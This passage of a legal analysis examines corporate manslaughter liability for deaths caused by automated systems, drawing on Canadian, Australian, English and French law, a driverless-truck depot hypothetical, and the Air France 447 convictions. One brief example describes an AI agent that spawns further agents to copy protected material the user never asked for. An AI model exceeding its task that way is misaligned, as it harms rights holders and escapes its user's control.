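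Canadian law therefore combines the conduct of different people in a more structured way than the 2007 Act does. An English jury considers the whole organisation and decides whether its senior management contributed substantially. A Canadian jury must find a complete offence in the combined conduct of particular people, then judge the senior officer separately. Under the Canadian approach, a company knows more exactly what it is accused of, but prosecutors need better evidence about who did what.

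### A scaffold and a runaway train

The best-known case under the new law did not require combining the faults of several people. On Christmas Eve 2009, workers employed by Metron Construction were repairing balconies on a Toronto apartment building from a suspended platform. The platform broke apart with six men on it and safety lines for only two. Four died, including the site supervisor, Fayzullo Fazilov, who had allowed them all on.

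Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death. It accepted that Fazilov was a senior officer, so his conduct was enough for both steps of section 22.1. The trial judge fined the company $200,000, and in 2013 the Ontario Court of Appeal raised this to $750,000, partly because companies might see the lower fine as a cost of doing business. In a separate trial, a judge convicted the project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, who had been at the scene and knew there were too few lines, and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

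Metron was also a small firm, and the manager whose conduct made it guilty was a supervisor working on the platform himself. CIPPIC also describes the case of Detour Gold, a mining company that pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after cyanide killed an employee. CIPPIC expects courts to apply the same reasoning to a company that designs or deploys an AI system with reckless disregard for life. That reading of the law seems right, but when companies plead guilty, judges have little reason to decide how broadly the statute applies.

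The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec, looked like a better test. On the night of 5 July 2013, Thomas Harding parked a Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway oil train on a slope above the town. He was its only crew member. He applied seven hand brakes, too few to hold the train, and left an engine running to keep the air brakes pressurized. The engine caught fire after he left. Firefighters shut it down, so the air brakes slowly released and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

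Prosecutors charged Harding, traffic controller Richard Labrie and operations manager Jean Demaitre with criminal negligence causing the deaths. Harding had tested the hand brakes without first releasing the locomotive's air brakes, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Labrie and Demaitre had learned of the fire but did not make sure the train was safe. The defence pointed to the railway's decision to run such trains with one crew member, which the federal regulator had allowed. In January 2018, after nine days of deliberation, the jury acquitted all three.

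Jurors in Canada cannot explain their verdicts, but the acquittals are what one would expect if each man made a real mistake and no single mistake was bad enough to convict. Parliament had written section 22.1 for that situation. Even after the acquittals, a jury trying the railway could have combined the conduct of Harding, Labrie and Demaitre, then asked whether the senior officers who chose single-person crews had taken proper care over training and brakes. Prosecutors had charged the railway too, but it was bankrupt, and they dropped the case against it a few months after the acquittals.

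### A company that cuts its monitors

Suppose the logistics company has six driverless trucks at each of its 50 depots and employs three monitors per depot on every shift. To save money, the head of operations reduces this to one. A monitor can watch only one truck at a time, so if monitors divide their attention evenly, the share of time each truck is unwatched rises from half to five-sixths.

Several people contributed to the decision. An analyst wrote the proposal using the developer's safety figures, which did not cover crouching people. A safety officer had a file of near misses but thought a colleague had already sent it to the head of operations. The head of operations approved the cut without asking for a trial. Three months later, a truck reversed over a mechanic while the monitor was watching another truck.

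Under the 2007 Act, the company owes its mechanic a duty of care as an employer. The jury could consider the mistakes of the analyst, the safety officer and the head of operations together. The CPS guidance lists near misses and cost cutting as relevant evidence. The head of operations decided how to supervise trucks at every depot, which meets the senior management test. If the manager of a single depot had made the cut on their own initiative, the jury would probably acquit the company, unless head office had set a budget that left the manager no choice.

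The company's best argument would be about causation. With three monitors, there was still only a 50% chance that someone would have been watching that truck, so the prosecution cannot be sure that the old staffing would have saved the mechanic. Prosecutors should therefore describe the breach as running trucks near pedestrians without adequate supervision, rather than as failing to employ two more people. They could then argue that if the company had met its duty, either someone would have been watching that truck or it would not have been moving. They would need expert evidence that even the old staffing was inadequate, or records showing that three monitors had reliably caught this kind of error.

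Section 250 would be harder to use. The head of operations is a senior manager with authority over staffing, but prosecutors would have to prove that this person committed gross negligence manslaughter. Under *Rose*, the jury would assess the risk from what was knowable at the time of the decision, which would exclude the contents of the file because the head of operations never received it. The case would be much stronger if the safety officer had sent the file and the head of operations had ignored it.

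In Canada, prosecutors could at the first step combine the conduct of the analyst, the safety officer and the monitor, if together it showed the wanton or reckless disregard for life that criminal negligence requires. At the second step, they would argue that a careful head of operations would have tested the new arrangement before using it in 50 depots.

| | 2007 Act | Section 250 | Canada's section 22.1 |
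|---|---|---|---|
| Whose failings can make up the offence | Everyone involved in managing or organising the activity | One senior manager | One or more representatives |
| What the prosecution must prove about senior people | They contributed substantially to the breach | One of them committed the whole crime | They departed markedly from proper care |
| Head of operations never saw the near-miss file | Conviction possible | Acquittal likely | Conviction possible |
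| Head of operations read the file and ignored it | Conviction likely if causation is proved | Conviction possible, subject to section 20 | Conviction likely if causation is proved |

The Canadian definition of a representative might also help prosecutors when the developer is a separate company. If the developer's staff maintain the trucks under a contract with the logistics company, prosecutors could argue that the developer is the logistics company's contractor and that the developer's mistakes therefore count at the first step. That would be harder to argue if the developer had only sold the software. Under the CPS guidance in England, prosecutors should consider each company separately, so the developer's failings would matter only in a case against the developer.

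Both the 2007 Act and section 22.1 measure a company's conduct against a standard of care. Neither lets prosecutors combine several people's innocent purposes into an intention. To convict a company of knowingly deceiving a safety regulator about how many monitors were on duty, section 250 would still require one guilty senior manager, and section 22.2 one guilty senior officer.

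## Captain Cook College: reading a company's intentions from its systems

In 2024, two judges of Australia's highest court inferred a company's intention from the way it had set up its procedures, without first finding a person in the company who shared that intention. The case was about student debts rather than deaths, and the penalties were civil. But it raised the problem that prosecutors could not overcome after the Herald disaster, which is how to judge a company when the harm comes from the way it operates. If a court can infer a company's intention or knowledge from its enrolment procedure, it might also infer them from the way a company tests and supervises driverless trucks.

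### Two safeguards and a fall in enrolments

Captain Cook College sold online diplomas in subjects such as business and information technology, at times charging 13,000 to 20,000 Australian dollars for a course. The federal government paid the fees, and the student owed the government that amount plus 20 percent. Students incurred the debt for each unit on its "census date", two weeks after the unit began, even if they had never logged in.

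The College recruited most of its students through sales agents, who earned 20 percent of the fee when a student passed the census dates. This gave agents a reason to sign up people who could not do the course or did not understand the debt, and the College knew that some agents were doing so.

The College had two safeguards. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent was no longer there, staff phoned to check that the applicant understood the debt and was able to study. Staff also withdrew students before the census date if they had not taken part online and could not be reached. The College knew how much the second safeguard mattered from the results of a partner company that ran some of its courses without it. About 85 percent of that company's students passed the census date without ever logging in.

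In 2015 agents complained that enrolment was too difficult and took students to other colleges. One manager urged the chief executive to keep both safeguards, but the College dropped them on 7 September. Agents could now start the phone call themselves while with the applicant, and staff stopped withdrawing students who never responded. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) sets out the results.

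| | Ten months before the change | Three months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those with no unit completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the College claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

Enrolments that produced a debt without a single login therefore rose from about 225 to about 5,200.

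### What the judges held

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the consumer regulator, sued the College, its parent company and Blake Wills, the parent's chief operating officer. Australian consumer law bans "unconscionable" business conduct, meaning conduct so far outside accepted commercial behaviour that it offends conscience. The ban expressly covers a "system of conduct", even if nobody identifies a particular victim. All seven judges ruled against the College and Wills.

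The College argued that it had never intended its agents to mislead anyone. It said that it had at most increased a risk, and that careless risk management is not unconscionable.

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot answered that the regulator did not have to prove such an intention. The College knew that misconduct by agents was common, could foresee that more of it would go undetected, and took advantage of the students affected. Justices Gleeson and Beech-Jones agreed with their reasons, so four of the seven judges rejected the argument without having to decide whether the College intended the misconduct.

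Justice Gordon went further, writing that companies "think" and act through systems that people design to achieve particular ends. The College had removed controls that it knew were protecting students, and it had done so to raise its profits by keeping more of them enrolled. She inferred that it meant to produce that result.

Justice Edelman reached a similar conclusion from the definition of intention. A person intends both their ends and the means they choose. Someone who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. The College's end was profit, and its chosen means included enrolling more people whom agents had misled or who could not do the course. The regulator did not have to show that any individual had chosen those means.

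It is less clear how many judges accepted this approach. Beech-Jones expressly agreed with the part of Gordon's judgment that sets out the theory, bringing the number who accepted it to three. Steward adopted Gordon's reasons for condemning the College's conduct but didn't discuss corporate intention. Gleeson described the regulator's case as one about what the College's "directing mind or minds" knew or should have known, which seems closer to the traditional approach. Gageler and Jagot did not use the theory. A later court could therefore treat it as persuasive but not binding, since the result did not depend on it. Edelman wrote that the principles would have far-reaching consequences in criminal law too.

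### The manager as accessory

Wills was liable because he was "knowingly concerned" in what the College did. He had chaired the meeting at which managers came to expect the change, and he had attended discussions of the partner company's results. The judges held that he was liable only if he knew the essential facts, but that he did not have to know a court would call the conduct unconscionable.

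They took this rule from criminal law, particularly *Giorgianni v The Queen* (1985). In that case, a truck whose brakes had failed hit several vehicles, killing and injuring people, and prosecutors charged the driver's employer as an accessory to dangerous driving. The High Court quashed the employer's conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict if he merely ought to have known about the brakes. On Edelman's reading, the employer had to believe that driving the truck presented a real risk to the public. The employer did not have to foresee the crash, but noticing odd wiring, or even knowing that the brakes might be defective, was not enough.

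Accessory liability is difficult to apply to a driverless truck, because an accessory needs a main offender and software cannot commit a crime. Under systems-based reasoning, the company could be the main offender if it committed the offence through its procedures. Prosecutors could then charge a manager as an accessory, much as the regulator sued Wills alongside the College, but they would have to prove that the manager personally knew the essential facts and took part.

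### Systems intentionality, step by step

Gordon and Edelman drew on the work of Elise Bant, a professor of private law and commercial regulation. Bant (2024), in *'Systems Intentionality'*, proposes that companies show their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow. As Gordon and Edelman applied the theory, a court would reason roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the system the company really used, which may differ from the one on paper. The College had contracts that required agents to be honest, a training programme and a complaints register, but the lower courts found that these did not protect students and saw no evidence that any officer believed they did.
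2. It asks what the system was set up to achieve, and by what means.
3. It asks what the company must have known for the system to make sense. Gordon's example is a predatory business that makes a profit only if vulnerable customers exist and it succeeds in exploiting them.
4. It attributes that purpose and knowledge to the company. The system is evidence of the company's intention, and in Bant's view it also embodies that intention, so the court does not need to look for a matching thought in an employee's head.

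Unlike collective knowledge, which US courts mostly refuse to extend to intent, the theory doesn't add together what different employees were thinking. Edelman still required that the people who control the company had authorised the system it built, but they need not have intended the harm.

Gordon listed evidence that could prove a system, including staff testimony, scripts, pay and promotion criteria, audits and the default settings of automated programs. Evidence from outside the company could include a pattern of harm to a particular group of customers.

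Suppose the logistics company at the depot writes its own software, which stops a truck when it calculates a more than 2 percent chance that a person is behind it. Most of these stops are false alarms, and together they take up ten hours of working time a week. The company raises the threshold to 20 percent with its directors' approval. Near misses rise from one a month to eight, but the company keeps the new setting, and in the fourth month a truck kills a mechanic. The engineer who changed the setting never saw the near-miss reports, and the safety officer who filed them did not know about the change.

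To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk. The old threshold is good evidence that it was, because the company would have had no reason to stop trucks at 2 percent unless it thought they might hit someone. The prosecutor could add the record of why the company changed the threshold, the near-miss reports, and proof that the company had a procedure for reviewing those reports but took no action.

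Intention to kill would be much harder to prove. The College earned fees from students who should never have enrolled, so keeping them enrolled was a means to its profit. The logistics company profits when trucks stop less often, but it gains nothing when one hits a mechanic. The death is a side effect. Edelman held that even foreseeing a consequence as inevitable is only evidence that someone chose it. So in cases about deaths, the theory would mainly help to prove knowledge or recklessness.

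### Diamantis on corporate minds and employed algorithms

In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that jurors should infer a company's mental state from its conduct and circumstances, as people ordinarily do with each other, instead of searching for a guilty employee. If a landlord disconnects a smoke alarm because it keeps going off, jurors can easily conclude that he knew there might be a fire. Diamantis would let them reason the same way about the company that raised its threshold.

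The prosecutor's evidence would be much the same as under Bant's theory, but the jury would consider the story as a whole without first having to identify a system. That makes the approach easier to use and riskier for defendants. Jurors who imagine the company as one person may assume that this person read the near-miss reports and remembered changing the threshold, when nobody at the company did both.

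Diamantis's later paper on automation, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), uses the philosophical idea that a mind can include the tools it relies on, such as the notebook of someone with a failing memory. On this view, the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. A prosecutor would have to show how closely the company relied on the system to make decisions, using evidence such as how often staff overruled it.

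*Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Courts could then apply respondeat superior and other existing rules. A prosecutor could prove control by showing that the company was able to retrain the software, change its settings or switch it off, and could prove benefit by showing that the company saved on wages. If the developer and deployer are separate firms, both might meet the test. The developer may update the software and collect a monthly fee for it, while the deployer sets the routes and employs fewer drivers.

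This would stop a company from escaping liability by replacing a driver with software. In a homicide case, however, prosecutors would still have to show that the algorithm met the crime's mental element. For criminal negligence, a court might compare the truck's driving with what it would expect of a human driver. For recklessness, prosecutors would also need something like the extended mind. The truck's log might show that the software had calculated a 15 percent chance that a person was behind the truck and reversed anyway. A human driver who did that would be reckless. But the software followed a threshold that the company had set, so the log is perhaps more useful as evidence of the company's decision than of a mental state in the truck.

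### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also use software's behaviour as evidence about the people and companies behind it. They worry that a system's independence will shield everyone involved from liability. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

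They propose that courts examine three characteristics of the system, each in place of something a court would normally look for in a person.

| Characteristic | What it stands in for | Possible evidence at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Training that rewarded speed heavily and barely penalised passing close to people |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | The log entry showing a 15 percent chance of a person |
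| Safety architecture | Standard of care | The 20 percent threshold, the stop button and tests of how fast monitors react |

A diagram called an Operational Agency Graph then links the system to the people and organisations that shaped its behaviour, so a court can divide culpability among developers, deployers and users. In the depot case, the graph might connect the death to the team that chose the training rewards, the directors who approved the new threshold and the manager who decided how many screens each monitor watched.

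A prosecutor would need more evidence than the diagram. Training rewards show what the developer wanted the software to do, but they do not prove that anyone at the company was aware of a risk of death. Mukherjee and Chang apply their framework to five cases in tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, including a collision involving an autonomous vehicle. The framework seems better suited to dividing damages in a civil claim than to proving homicide, though investigators could still use it to decide whose emails to read first.

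### Australia's rules on corporate culture and combined negligence

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 already lets courts look beyond individuals to a company's culture. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or failed to maintain one that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it.

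If it were a federal crime to run driverless trucks recklessly without effective supervision, prosecutors could use section 12.3 against the logistics company. Their evidence might include bonuses for moving more trailers, near-miss reports that nobody answered, and supervisors who criticised monitors for pressing the stop button. A written policy that put safety first would be a weak defence if everyday practice contradicted it.

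Under section 12.4, a company can be criminally negligent even if no individual was, provided its conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole". The court may combine the conduct of any number of employees, agents and officers. The Code gives two examples of relevant evidence: inadequate supervision and inadequate systems for getting information to the people who need it. The second closely matches the depot, where the near-miss reports never reached the engineer. Unlike the British and Canadian statutes, section 12.4 does not require any particular failing by senior managers.

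Prosecutors have hardly ever used these provisions, so courts have said little about how to prove a corporate culture. This is partly because the Code governs federal offences, while the Australian states prosecute most homicides. Parliament has also excluded the provisions from much of financial services law. Prosecutors can often use workplace safety offences instead, as in England.

The Code has another gap when a machine causes a death. Section 12.2 attributes a physical act to a company if an employee, agent or officer performed it, and a truck is none of these. Prosecutors would have to base the charge on something a person did, such as releasing the software or sending the truck out. Diamantis's employee rule would fill that gap, but only if legislators or courts adopted it.

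### Bad organisation, missing records and learned behaviour

All these theories could lead courts to punish a badly organised company as if it had intended harm. Gordon called systems "inherently purposive" but also accepted that they can develop organically. Many workplace routines survive because nobody has thought about them for years. If a depot's staff gradually stopped logging near misses, the result might look like a policy of ignoring danger, even though no one had chosen it.

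The trial judge in the College's case said that the situation would have been "quite different" if the College had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. Gageler and Jagot likewise distinguished its conduct from a commercial judgment that merely turned out to be wrong. The inference of intention was strong because the College had, for financial reasons, removed safeguards that it knew were effective, and had kept claiming fees after the results were clear. A court could require similar evidence before finding intention or knowledge, and treat an unexamined routine as at most negligent. That would keep the theory fair but limit it to relatively few cases.

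Companies might respond by writing less down. They might even hesitate to install a safeguard, because removing it later would be evidence against them. A company that had set its threshold at 20 percent from the start would have left prosecutors less evidence than one that began at 2 percent and later raised it to 20, although the first company's trucks would have been dangerous for longer.

A company can't hide everything, however, because it needs some records to operate. It cannot pay commission without a rule for calculating it or run a truck without settings in the software. Prosecutors can also use a pattern of injuries that people outside the company have recorded. Under section 12.3, they might also argue that a company that kept no safety records failed to maintain a culture of compliance. But they would probably lose one advantage that the regulator had against Wills. When he chose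 not to testify, the civil courts inferred that his evidence would not have helped him. Criminal courts generally cannot draw that inference from a defendant's silence.

Learned behaviour is a harder problem because a model may do something that nobody at the company chose or expected. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which neither the developer nor the user could have predicted the system's behaviour.

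Bant's theory can still cover the company's decisions about the model, including what to reward in training, which tests to run, when to release the software and whether to keep using it after the first reports of trouble. If a truck has twice reversed towards people in yellow rain jackets and the company leaves it running, the third incident reflects the company's choice, even though nobody programmed the fault.

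A guilty choice is harder to find behind the first incident. If the company tested the truck thoroughly and had no reason to suspect a problem with yellow jackets, its systems show neither intention nor knowledge, and probably no negligence. Diamantis's employee rule could still attribute the truck's conduct to the company, but would not establish a guilty mind. Krook would make developers liable for public harm and systemic risks through corporate governance offences and strict liability offences. A strict liability offence could cover the first death because it does not require fault, but that is easier to justify for a fine under a safety law than for a homicide conviction.

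## Air France 447: the crew, the airline and the manufacturer

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus and Air France had reason to expect the failure that led to the crash, because airlines had reported 16 similar incidents to Airbus since 2005. In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, although the pilots had stalled an aircraft that was still able to fly.

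The A330's autopilot was conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers. The case matters because when the autopilot stopped, two pilots who had been monitoring it suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, at night and in cloud, with no message to identify what had gone wrong. Airbus was the developer, Air France the deployer and the pilots the human monitors.

### From the autopilot to the sea

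The most detailed account of the flight is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. Like the NTSB, the BEA does not assign blame. The report uses data from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, so its computers can compare their readings. Shortly after 2:10 am, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, the measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier for a scheduled rest. The copilot who was flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague in the captain's seat had 6,547.

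| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up sharply |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly, then again 3 seconds later |
| 11 seconds | His colleague says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot increases thrust and keeps pulling up |
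| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot did so only briefly, and neither he nor his colleagues said that the aircraft was stalling.

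At first, the crew needed to do very little. The BEA's simulation suggests that if the copilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to one side but barely changed altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic aids and hold a known combination of nose angle and engine thrust.

The aircraft's design made this harder to work out. Its computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it, but they had switched to a mode without that protection. The computers had detected that the measured speeds differed, but the central display listed the consequences of this fault without naming it. Guidance bars on the pilots' screens disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the copilot should pull up.

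The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. So deep in the stall, lowering the nose could restart the warning and raising it could silence it. On at least two occasions the copilot pulled up after the warning restarted. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft by the time the captain returned to the cockpit.

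### Would another crew have coped?

The BEA's specialists in human behaviour asked whether a different crew would have responded the same way. Much of the later criminal case depended on the answer, because both companies blamed the pilots. The investigators studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings.

| What the crew of flight 447 did | What the BEA found about other crews |
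|---|---|
| Were startled when the autopilot disconnected | Surprise was normal for any crew |
| Did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed | There was no sign that any of the 13 crews had used it |
| Did not act on the first brief stall warnings | Almost all crews who heard such a warning thought it irrelevant |
| Climbed steeply and kept the nose up | The others stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from deliberate descents |
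| Never recognised the stall | None of the 13 aircraft stalled |

Of the five failures, only the first three were typical. The BEA attributed the copilot's first sharp pull to shock and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or may still have wanted to climb out of the cloud, as he had before the autopilot disconnected. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with an approaching stall.

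Both copilots had practised responding to a loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier. But the exercise had none of the failure messages that filled the display on flight 447, and neither copilot had trained at high altitude for this failure or for flying by hand. Their stall exercises had also taken place at low altitude, and the warning had come when they expected it.

This evidence helps both sides. Thirteen crews with much the same preparation had survived, which suggests that something particular to this crew led to the crash. Yet those crews had not done what Airbus relied on pilots to do in its safety analysis.

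### What Airbus and the regulator made of the earlier incidents

Airbus had classified a sudden loss of several speed readings as "major", one grade below "hazardous", on the assumption that crews would be trained in the procedure. Nine of the 16 incidents took place in 2008 and three in early 2009. A stall warning sounded in six of them. After each incident, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it left the grade unchanged.

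That conclusion may have been right about the systems, but it left out the pilots' response, which was part of the reason for the grade. The BEA found that Airbus, Air France and the authorities had considered the risk under control because a procedure existed. Because no aircraft had strayed far from its path, nobody asked why crews kept failing to use the procedure.

A run of safe outcomes is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If one in ten crews would crash after this failure, the chance of 13 crews in a row surviving would still be about 25 percent (0.9^13). None of the 13 flights crashed, but it was alarming that none of the crews had used the procedure.

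The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversaw the A330's safety, heard of no new cases between November 2005 and September 2008. It then received a letter from the head of Air Caraïbes, an airline that had decided to replace its probes with a newer model after two incidents. Airbus presented 17 cases to EASA that December and said the fleet was still safe to fly. In March 2009 EASA agreed that the grade should remain "major" and decided not to make the new probes compulsory. Air France was changing its probes anyway, and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

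### How French law makes a company guilty

Under France's Penal Code, a company is guilty of an offence that one of its "organs or representatives" commits on its behalf. An organ is a body or officer with legal power to run the company, such as the board or the chief executive. Courts also treat people as representatives if management has properly delegated authority to them, for example over safety. French law therefore bases a company's guilt on the offence of a person inside it, as the English identification doctrine does, but delegation can extend the rule to people below board level.

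Involuntary manslaughter in France requires only negligence, so prosecutors do not have to show that the carelessness was gross, as they would in England, or that anyone was aware of the danger. Pascal Weil, representing Air France, told the appeal court that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). That belief would be a real defence to a charge of recklessness, but it is a weak defence to one of negligence, because a sincere belief can still be careless.

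The Code is stricter on companies than on individuals when they cause a death indirectly. Someone causes a death indirectly by helping to create the situation that made it possible, or by failing to take steps that would have prevented it. Since a reform in 2000, which Parliament passed partly to protect mayors from prosecution over local accidents, an individual who indirectly causes a death is guilty only if their fault was more serious than ordinary negligence. The person must have either deliberately breached a specific safety duty or committed a blatant fault that exposed others to a grave risk the person could not have been unaware of. The reform did not extend this protection to companies, so a manager's ordinary negligence can make the company guilty even when the manager has committed no crime.

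This helps explain why only the two companies stood trial. Airways, an aviation magazine, reported that some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executive had faced charges. But under the same rule, a pilot whose own actions directly cause a death can be convicted for negligence alone, so the law protects a manager who cuts training more than a pilot who lacks it. The crew of flight 447 died and so could not be prosecuted, but if they had survived, they might have been the easiest people to convict.

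The maximum fine is 45,000 euros for an individual and five times that, 225,000 euros, for a company. The limit doesn't rise with the number of victims, so for 228 deaths it came to less than 1,000 euros each.

### From dismissal to conviction

The investigating judges dismissed the case on 29 August 2019 for insufficient evidence. In May 2021, after the families appealed, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered a trial. At the trial, the prosecutors described a conviction as "impossible", and in April 2023 the court acquitted Air France and Airbus.

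The prosecutors appealed ten days later, saying they wanted the case to go through every stage the law allowed. The appeal, a full retrial under French law, ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for convictions. The court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026, key points).

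A second official summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists six faults, all of them negligence.

| Company | Fault | What the court said about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The display gave no general message explaining the cause of the failure | A message in the first seconds would have let the crew react properly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident | The procedure would have let the crew react properly |
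| Airbus | It underestimated the failure by keeping it at "major" | A higher grade would have allowed EASA to order changes in training and ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines | Airlines put off essential decisions about training |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | Crews could not deal with the failure |
| Air France | It made poor use of its own crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots lacked information they needed |

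The finding about EASA is the easiest to dispute. By December 2008 EASA had seen the list of incidents and reached the same view as Airbus, so Airbus's grade did not stop it from forming its own. The criticism is fairer for the previous three years, when EASA heard about none of the incidents. If a developer reports accidents to a regulator while assuring it that supervisors can handle them, the regulator's agreement may give the developer little protection in court.

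### Why two courts disagreed about causation

The 2023 court had also found that the companies made errors of "imprudence", but it saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Such a link is hard to prove because nobody can be certain that this copilot would have lowered the nose even if Air France had trained its crews at high altitude. The trial judge in *Misra*, the English case about two doctors, set prosecutors a similar test.

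That test is especially hard to meet when a precaution depends on how a person responds to it. Volvo could simulate what its brakes would have done in the Tempe crash, but nobody can test how a frightened pilot would have reacted with better training.

The appeal court instead held that each of the six faults had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation that made the deaths possible, which is close to the Penal Code's description of an indirect cause. On this approach, the prosecution must prove that the fault helped to put the crew in that situation, but need not prove that the crew would otherwise have escaped. It was certain that the pilots faced a failure that their display did not name and that they had never practised at altitude, but uncertain what they would have done with a better display and better training.

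The court therefore also rejected outright the companies' argument that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Suppose that a swimming pool hires a lifeguard without checking that he can swim, and he fails to reach a drowning child. The pool's negligence is still a cause of the death, because a check would have guarded against exactly that failure. Similarly, the companies were at fault for leaving crews unprepared, and that fault caused harm through an unprepared crew's confusion.

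The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, which goes further than its reasoning supports. If the companies' faults were indirect causes, something else caused the crash more directly, and the flight recorders show that this was the copilot's handling of the aircraft. The phrase makes better sense as a statement about blame, meaning that the court did not hold the crew's mistakes against them. The pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as confirmation that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

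The appeal court's approach risks making liability too broad, because almost any lapse in training or design helps to create the situation in which a later accident happens. The requirement that the fault made a difference to the accident limits this risk, but some of the six findings meet it more convincingly than others.

The missing message is one of the stronger points. The pilots noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but then read out a series of other failures as if each were a separate problem. A single line naming the cause could have connected these failures and pointed the pilots to the right procedure. The missing stall recovery procedure is a weaker point, because a crew has to know that it is stalling before it can use one. The court relied on experts who said that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, whereas the BEA thought that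 soon afterwards only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have saved it. According to the summary, the procedure would have "allowed" the crew to react correctly, which doesn't necessarily mean that they would have done so.

### The companies' objections

Both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. Air France likewise pointed out that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

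These objections show that experienced lawyers could look at the same evidence and reach the opposite result. That is a reason for unease about a criminal conviction, but it doesn't establish which result was right. Appeal courts exist to correct lower courts' mistakes, and the prosecutors had changed their minds by the time of the retrial. The companies made a stronger, factual argument in court, that crews on other flights had experienced the same failure and kept flying.

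The Court of Cassation will not consider that argument, because it reviews questions of law, not fact. One likely question is whether "indirect but certain" describes a sufficient causal link or one that is only probable. Another is whether the appeal court properly identified the organs or representatives who committed the faults. The Court of Cassation once allowed judges to presume that someone of that rank must have been responsible, but for more than a decade it has generally required them to say who. The published list of faults names nobody, so the answer may depend on how the full judgment, which is more than 400 pages long, deals with this requirement.

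The convictions were still under appeal in July 2026, and so not final (BTW Media, 2026). If the Court of Cassation annuls them, it may send the case back for another trial. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for some of the families, said a further full retrial was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### When a developer knows that the handover will fail

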